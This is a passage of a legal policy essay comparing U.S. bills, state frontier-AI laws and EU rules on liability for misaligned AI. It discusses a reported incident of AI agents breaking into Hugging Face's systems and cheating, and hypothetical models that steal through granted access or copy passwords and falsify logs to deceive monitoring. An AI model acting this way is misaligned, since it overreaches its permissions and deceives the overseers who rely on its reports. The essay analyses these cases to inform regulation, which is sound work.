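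The bill also defines harm more broadly than the Restatement does. Its definition includes financial injury, which would cover what Hugging Face spent on its investigation. It includes distortion of a person's behavior too, but only if a reasonable person would find it "highly offensive", so the slight effects of the flattering ChatGPT update might not count.

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. A more specific objection is that the bill probably wouldn't cover the July incident. Its definition of a developer includes a company that builds an AI system for its own commercial use, so the drafters seem to have considered internal use. But they kept the Restatement's test for a defective design, which requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative was available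 "at the time of sale or distribution". The bill's version of strict liability has the same condition. A claimant doesn't have to show an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", but it's unclear whether this also removes the need for a sale.

Hugging Face might also be the wrong kind of claimant. The bill counts companies as persons who can bring a claim, but its enforcement section lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Congress could fix both problems with a few words.

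The definition of design would be harder to fix. It covers unexpected behavior that is part of the "usual result" of the developer's process, and the agents' cheating was common enough to qualify. In the earlier example of an office model that steals money once in 10 billion tasks, the developer would argue that theft is not a usual result. The claimant would answer that every copy has the tendency to steal, which seems the better reading. But a jury would still have to decide what the developer should have done instead, and classifying the behavior as "design" wouldn't help it do so.

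### Treating a malfunction as the fault

Another solution is to infer a defect from the malfunction itself, without examining the design. Many states already let a jury do this when the malfunction is clear, as when a toaster explodes, and the AI LEAD Act would allow a similar inference. Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a matching rule in negligence law, where it would apply whether or not anyone had sold the model.

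Under his rule, a claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. He suggests that a model has malfunctioned if it does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong for a human, or if it violates a clear expectation of safety held by its user or other people. The July break-in easily meets the first condition and probably meets the second. Neither condition depends on a behavior specification, which a research prototype might not have.

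The rule would also help claimants who can't find an expert. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent evaluators used to work for the leading AI companies and may still own shares in them. Evaluators also depend on those companies for access to models, so they have reasons not to testify against the companies.

His proposal is based on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old negligence doctrine that applies to accidents that usually happen because somebody was careless. The main objection is that this may not be true of misaligned AI. Suppose there are equal numbers of careful and careless developers, and that each year the careless ones' models break into other companies' systems ten times and the careful ones' models once. Ten of the 11 break-ins then come from careless developers, so a jury can reasonably infer carelessness. But suppose nobody yet knows how to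 prevent this behavior reliably, and the careful developers' models cause eight break-ins a year. Careless developers then account for only 10 of 18, barely more than half, so the inference gets weaker as the behavior gets harder to prevent.

Ramakrishnan's rule partly allows for this, because the jury may infer carelessness but doesn't have to. The developer has the records and can show what precautions it took. Ramakrishnan is also open to a narrow form of strict liability for the most alarming malfunctions, under which the jury wouldn't need to infer carelessness.

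Hugging Face would still need a court to allow recovery for its kind of loss. Ramakrishnan suggests a new duty of care based on criminal law. Under it, a developer could owe damages for purely financial harm if its model behaved much like a human criminal. That would close the gap left by *Hamidi*, but courts would have to decide which crimes give rise to the duty.

A malfunction rule also applies only after a malfunction, so it would not cover the office model before its first real theft, even if staged trials had already shown that it tended to steal.

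### Liability for hacking by AI agents

The third repair is to make developers and users directly liable for what their agents do. Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on "rogue" AI agents on September 30, 2026, where he said, "At the end of the day, they're a product", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But the AI Agent Accountability Act, which he announced the next day with the Democrat Chris Murphy, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, rather than rely on product liability.

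That law already lets victims sue hackers for their losses, including the cost of responding to an attack. But it generally requires intent, and no human intended the July attack. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that this could limit the use of hacking laws against AI companies. The law also expressly bars claims for negligent software design.

According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An agent's operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Federal and state prosecutors could also bring cases over attempted hacks.

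OpenAI was both developer and operator in July, and it knew that its agents might be able to hack, since it was measuring how well they could. A case under this bill would therefore depend mostly on whether its precautions were reasonable. Nobody would have to prove a sale, a defect or an alternative design. Murphy also wants executives to face possible prison sentences, which, unlike damages, don't lose their force when a company goes bankrupt.

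The exact liability standard in Hawley's plan is uncertain. Roll Call describes the plan as liability for "reckless" design and deployment. Recklessness is usually harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable precautions because it normally means ignoring a known danger, and OpenAI's managers could say they hadn't understood the warning signs in May.

One objection is that the bill could discourage testing, as Ramakrishnan fears liability does in general. A company that runs a test like ExploitGym creates a record of how well its agent can hack, and a prosecutor could use that record in a criminal case under this bill.

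The bill is also narrow. The office model in the earlier example has the company's permission to control its payments, so it can move the money without breaking into anything. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the hacking law by searching a database he was allowed to use, even though his purpose was forbidden. An agent that misused its own legitimate access might fall outside the law for the same reason. An agent that manipulated people or helped to build a weapon might also fall outside it. Ohm's other suggestion, strict liability for deaths and serious injuries, has a similar limit. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed it for AI-related cyber incidents.

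Neither bill has become law. The AI LEAD Act's sponsors introduced it on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the same day. It is unclear whether the newer bill has been introduced. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, only announces the bill. LaCasse writes that the two senators had announced plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, writes that they had already done so. Any bill that the current Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

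They may then find Congress more receptive, because Democrats will control both chambers from January. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the hearing were more concerned about falling behind China. In October, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Her colleagues are preparing further legislation on company liability, which would also require independent tests of advanced AI systems, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026).

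## Frontier AI statutes: defining danger by behavior instead of injury

The liability bills before Congress mostly apply after an AI system has caused damage or attempted to. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written rules that developers must follow before any damage occurs. Because those rules have to define danger without relying on an injury, they come closer than most legal texts to defining catastrophic misalignment directly.

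### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with revenues above $500 million a year.

Its central term is "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control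 of its developer or user.

The definition therefore combines a size of injury with a kind of behavior, but neither has to have happened yet. The earlier office model that steals money once in 10 billion tasks would probably qualify if the loss were slightly over $1 billion. The hacking bill might not cover that model, but California's list includes theft. The definition also covers a developer's own use of its model, so no sale is necessary.

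SB 53's other main term, "critical safety incident", covers events that have already happened. A developer has 15 days after discovering one to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

All but one of these incidents require harm. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury, and a catastrophic risk counts only once it has caused harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

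A model that might escape its developer's control can pose a catastrophic risk, but an escape that hurts nobody isn't by itself a reportable incident. Late amendments narrowed some types of incident to those "that actually result in harm", according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it falls outside the loss-of-control category, although some observers called it the first real loss of control over an AI system. It could count only as deception, and lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law requires.

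### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions almost word for word, including the requirement of death or bodily injury for loss of control. It gives developers less time to report an incident, 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the act gives private citizens no right to sue.

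In June 2025, New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That is close to the standard for recalling a car, and it would have let the state treat a model as unfit before an accident. The governor negotiated changes with lawmakers, and the final version has no such ban. She signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

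### Harm and propensity in Europe

The EU's AI Act (2024) defines a "serious incident" mainly by its results. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to a death, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Physical injury isn't always necessary, but a model that only shows a dangerous tendency hasn't caused a serious incident.

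Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter have to assess the risk of loss of control in their most advanced models. The code describes this as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Developers are also expected to study a model's "propensities", such as misalignment with human intentions, power-seeking, and harmful resistance to changes in its goals.

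This is close to what alignment researchers mean by misalignment. However, the code uses these propensities as topics for a risk assessment, not as a test a model can fail. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they largely decide for themselves what counts as acceptable.

### Two broader bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on the day California's governor signed SB 53. The bill defines an "adverse AI incident" to include loss of control, "scheming behavior", threats to critical infrastructure, the risk that an enemy could use an AI system as a weapon, and a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The definition also covers attempts to cause such incidents.

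Of the definitions here, this one comes closest to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit's team describes, because it covers damage to institutions. But it requires an "incident relating to" an AI system. When millions of companies replace workers with AI over 20 years, it is hard to say which system the incident relates to or when it happened.

The bill defines loss of control even more broadly, to include any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, breaks its designers' rules, or pursues goals they didn't intend. That is close to a standard definition of misalignment, and it sets no minimum level of danger. The flattering ChatGPT update would count because it departed from OpenAI's Model Spec, and so would a chatbot that wrote 120 words when a user asked for 100. A developer whose model handled a billion requests a day and ignored an instruction in one of every thousand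 would have a million adverse incidents a day.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that it grew out of a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act keeps California's definition of catastrophic risk with small changes but drops the injury requirement from two of the four types of incident. A developer would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. That would very probably cover the July break-in, although the bill's definitions don't explain what "loss of control" means.

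### Four kinds of definition

These laws and bills rely on four different ideas of danger, and most of them use more than one.

| What the definition refers to | Where it appears | Must someone be hurt first? |
|---|---|---|
| Completed injury | The AI Act's "serious incident" (except breaches of rights); most incidents in California and New York | Yes |
| Risk of injury | "Catastrophic risk" in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act | No |
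| Forbidden behavior | "Scheming behavior" in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill; deceiving the developer in California and New York, if this also shows increased risk | No |
| Loss of control | The EU code, the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No |

Product liability already uses the first two, since a claim requires a completed injury and a design defect is mostly a risk of injury. The other two add something new, because an inspector could in principle establish them without predicting how many people would die, just as one could establish that Waymo's cars broke the traffic rule.

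### A model that lies to its developer

Suppose a company sells a frontier model that writes software. While working for a customer, the model copies passwords it doesn't need, then edits its activity log so that the developer's monitoring software shows only routine tests. A week later, an engineer notices that the log doesn't match the customer's records. Nobody has used the passwords or lost anything.

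Most of California's deception test is easy to apply: the model must have deceived its developer, defeated the monitoring by doing so, and done this in ordinary use rather than in a staged test. It is hard to judge whether the deception demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

Whether a falsified log materially raises the estimated risk depends on how often harmless models falsify logs too. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has a catastrophic tendency. A model with that tendency has a 50% chance of falsifying its log in any given month, while an ordinary model has a 5% chance of doing so, merely to make its work look tidy. If the model falsifies its log, the chance that it has the catastrophic tendency rises from 1% to about 9%, which is surely a material increase. But if ordinary models falsify their logs as often as dangerous ones, the chance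 stays at 1%, and the developer has nothing to report.

As this kind of lying becomes more common, each lie proves less and the duty to report it weakens. The developer also makes the first judgment, using figures that nobody outside the company may have seen. Both an honest developer and a self-serving one could decide not to report this lie.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses a much simpler test. It defines "scheming behavior" as behavior "to deceive human designers or operators", so the false log is an adverse AI incident if the model was deceiving someone rather than making a mistake, whatever the log implies about catastrophe. A model that wrongly reports running a test may only have made a mistake, but deleting the record of copying passwords is harder to explain that way.

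This definition has fewer legal consequences, though. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy to estimate how likely such incidents are. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request, and those that released a model without cooperating would pay a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But the bill has no separate duty to report a lie like this one, and it doesn't require a model to pass the tests before release, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had schemed in every test.

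California's definition is therefore harder to meet, but meeting it creates a duty. The Senate bill's definition fits misalignment better, though it mainly serves to collect statistics, and neither definition makes it unlawful to sell the model.

### Catastrophe counted in deaths and dollars

Critics can object that these laws still depend on injury. In California, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. A fault that killed 50 people in each of 100 incidents would kill 5,000 without meeting that definition. The definition also wouldn't cover a permanent loss of control over an AI system that killed nobody and damaged nothing.

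Defenders have a good answer to part of this objection. The number refers to deaths a model could cause, so the definition can apply before anyone dies. Fifty deaths is also a low threshold for a catastrophe. A model that could permanently escape human control would almost certainly pose a material risk of killing more than 50 people, so the definition would cover it even if the worst outcome were something other than deaths. Lawmakers also needed some threshold to avoid regulating small companies and ordinary software.

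That answer doesn't help with thinly spread harm. In the earlier illustration, a flattering model did $1 billion of harm in losses of $2 each. The harm didn't occur in a single incident, and much of it wasn't property damage. The answer also doesn't help with gradual disempowerment, in which no model evades anyone's control.

### "Materially increased" risk

Critics also object to the word "materially", because there is no agreed way to measure an increase in catastrophic risk. If experts put the chance of a disaster anywhere from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 50 million, they can't easily say whether a particular lie by a model has raised it.

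Defenders can reply that the law often uses vague words like this. American companies must disclose material facts to their investors, though no formula determines which facts are material. Juries decide whether a risk was unreasonable. A duty to report is also less burdensome than a duty to pay damages, so an imprecise threshold does less harm.

This reply would be stronger if outsiders could check the developer's judgment. Investors can sue a company that hides bad news, and they often learn of the concealment when the share price falls. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and outsiders see nothing when a developer decides that a model's lie was immaterial. New York's standard of reasonable belief helps a little, because a developer can't escape it by never reaching a conclusion. The FRONTIER Act would avoid the problem for loss of control by dropping the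 risk condition, but it would keep that condition for deception.

### Failures that are not on the list

Lists of forbidden behavior can also miss failures that nobody anticipated. Suppose a model running a city's water plant without human supervision cuts back on disinfectant to meet a cost target, and 200 people die. If a human manager had done this, prosecutors would more likely charge manslaughter than murder, and manslaughter isn't on California's list. The model also hasn't hacked anything or evaded human control. So the risk of this disaster might not legally be a "catastrophic risk", although it closely resembles what Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting.

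Even for the crimes on the list, a court would have to decide what it means for a model's conduct to be murder "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Murder depends partly on state of mind, so the court would have to imagine what that human was thinking.

Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of the models and developers it covers. This duty does not extend to the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

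The best defense of a short list is that developers know what to prepare for and lawmakers can add to it. A catch-all term has the opposite problem, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition of loss of control shows. The EU code is a reasonable compromise. It requires every signatory to assess a few named risks, including loss of control, and to look for others that its own model might pose. This requirement would probably have covered the water plant case.

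### Reports instead of verdicts

The most important objection is that the state laws mostly produce documents. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature notes that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for not following it. For a company that barely counts as large, the penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

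This recreates the problem of the weak behavior specification, because each developer decides how much to promise. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that the law has no systematic way to check whether developers keep these promises. The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

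Supporters see the reports as a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the strategy as starting with transparency and building evidence for later regulation. This makes sense because no one knows much about how often AI models behave dangerously. Manufacturers and regulators could act on pacemakers and robotaxis because they had records of failures, and a few years of incident reports might provide similar records for AI models. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger, even one that hasn't hurt anyone.

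The incident reports will be of limited use to future claimants, however, because California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymous summaries. The published frameworks and safety reports would be more useful to a family or company trying to prove a defect, since they show what a developer knew and promised at the time of release.

### A risk-utility test without an injury

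The FRONTIER Act would require more than reports from the largest companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether their protections against catastrophe were adequate. "Adequate" means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

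That is close to product liability's risk-utility test, but it requires no victim, claimant or sale. Unlike product liability, the assessments would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

But the bill's definition weighs a model's risk against its benefits, while the risk-utility test weighs the risk a safeguard would prevent against the safeguard's cost. Take the earlier model with a 1-in-50,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, or an expected loss of $200 million, which a $50 million safeguard would prevent. Under the risk-utility test, the model is defective without the safeguard. But if the model's benefits are worth $10 billion, they already outweigh the risk by 50 to 1, so the company could apparently leave the safeguard out under the bill's definition, though regulations under the bill could demand more.

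The bill is stricter than Texas law when no safeguard exists. If the same model's benefits were worth only $100 million, it would fail the bill's test, but a claimant in Texas would lose because there was no safer alternative design.

Failing the test wouldn't automatically take a model off the market. Companies could be fined for avoiding or obstructing these assessments or misleading the government, but not for doing badly on them. The power to stop a model belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend its development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", without first identifying a fix. An order could cover later versions made by modifying the same weights, so a developer couldn't escape it by retraining the model slightly.

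The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". On a literal reading, a model with a 1-in-50,000 chance of disaster poses a present risk, even if any disaster is years away. A developer's lawyers would argue that "imminent" must refer to the disaster, because otherwise the Secretary could suspend almost any frontier model. If courts agreed, the suspension power would be much less useful against a model that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped.

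### Congress since September 2026

Congress has passed none of this. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Democratic Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee session on the bill in September and, prompted by the Hugging Face incident, rules on containing models. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

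Senators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). President Trump's opposition to regulation was another obstacle (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*).

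The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the Democrats' victory could lead to a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want uniform national rules. A federal law that replaced California's and New York's could make every loss of control reportable or leave developers with a narrower definition than they have now.
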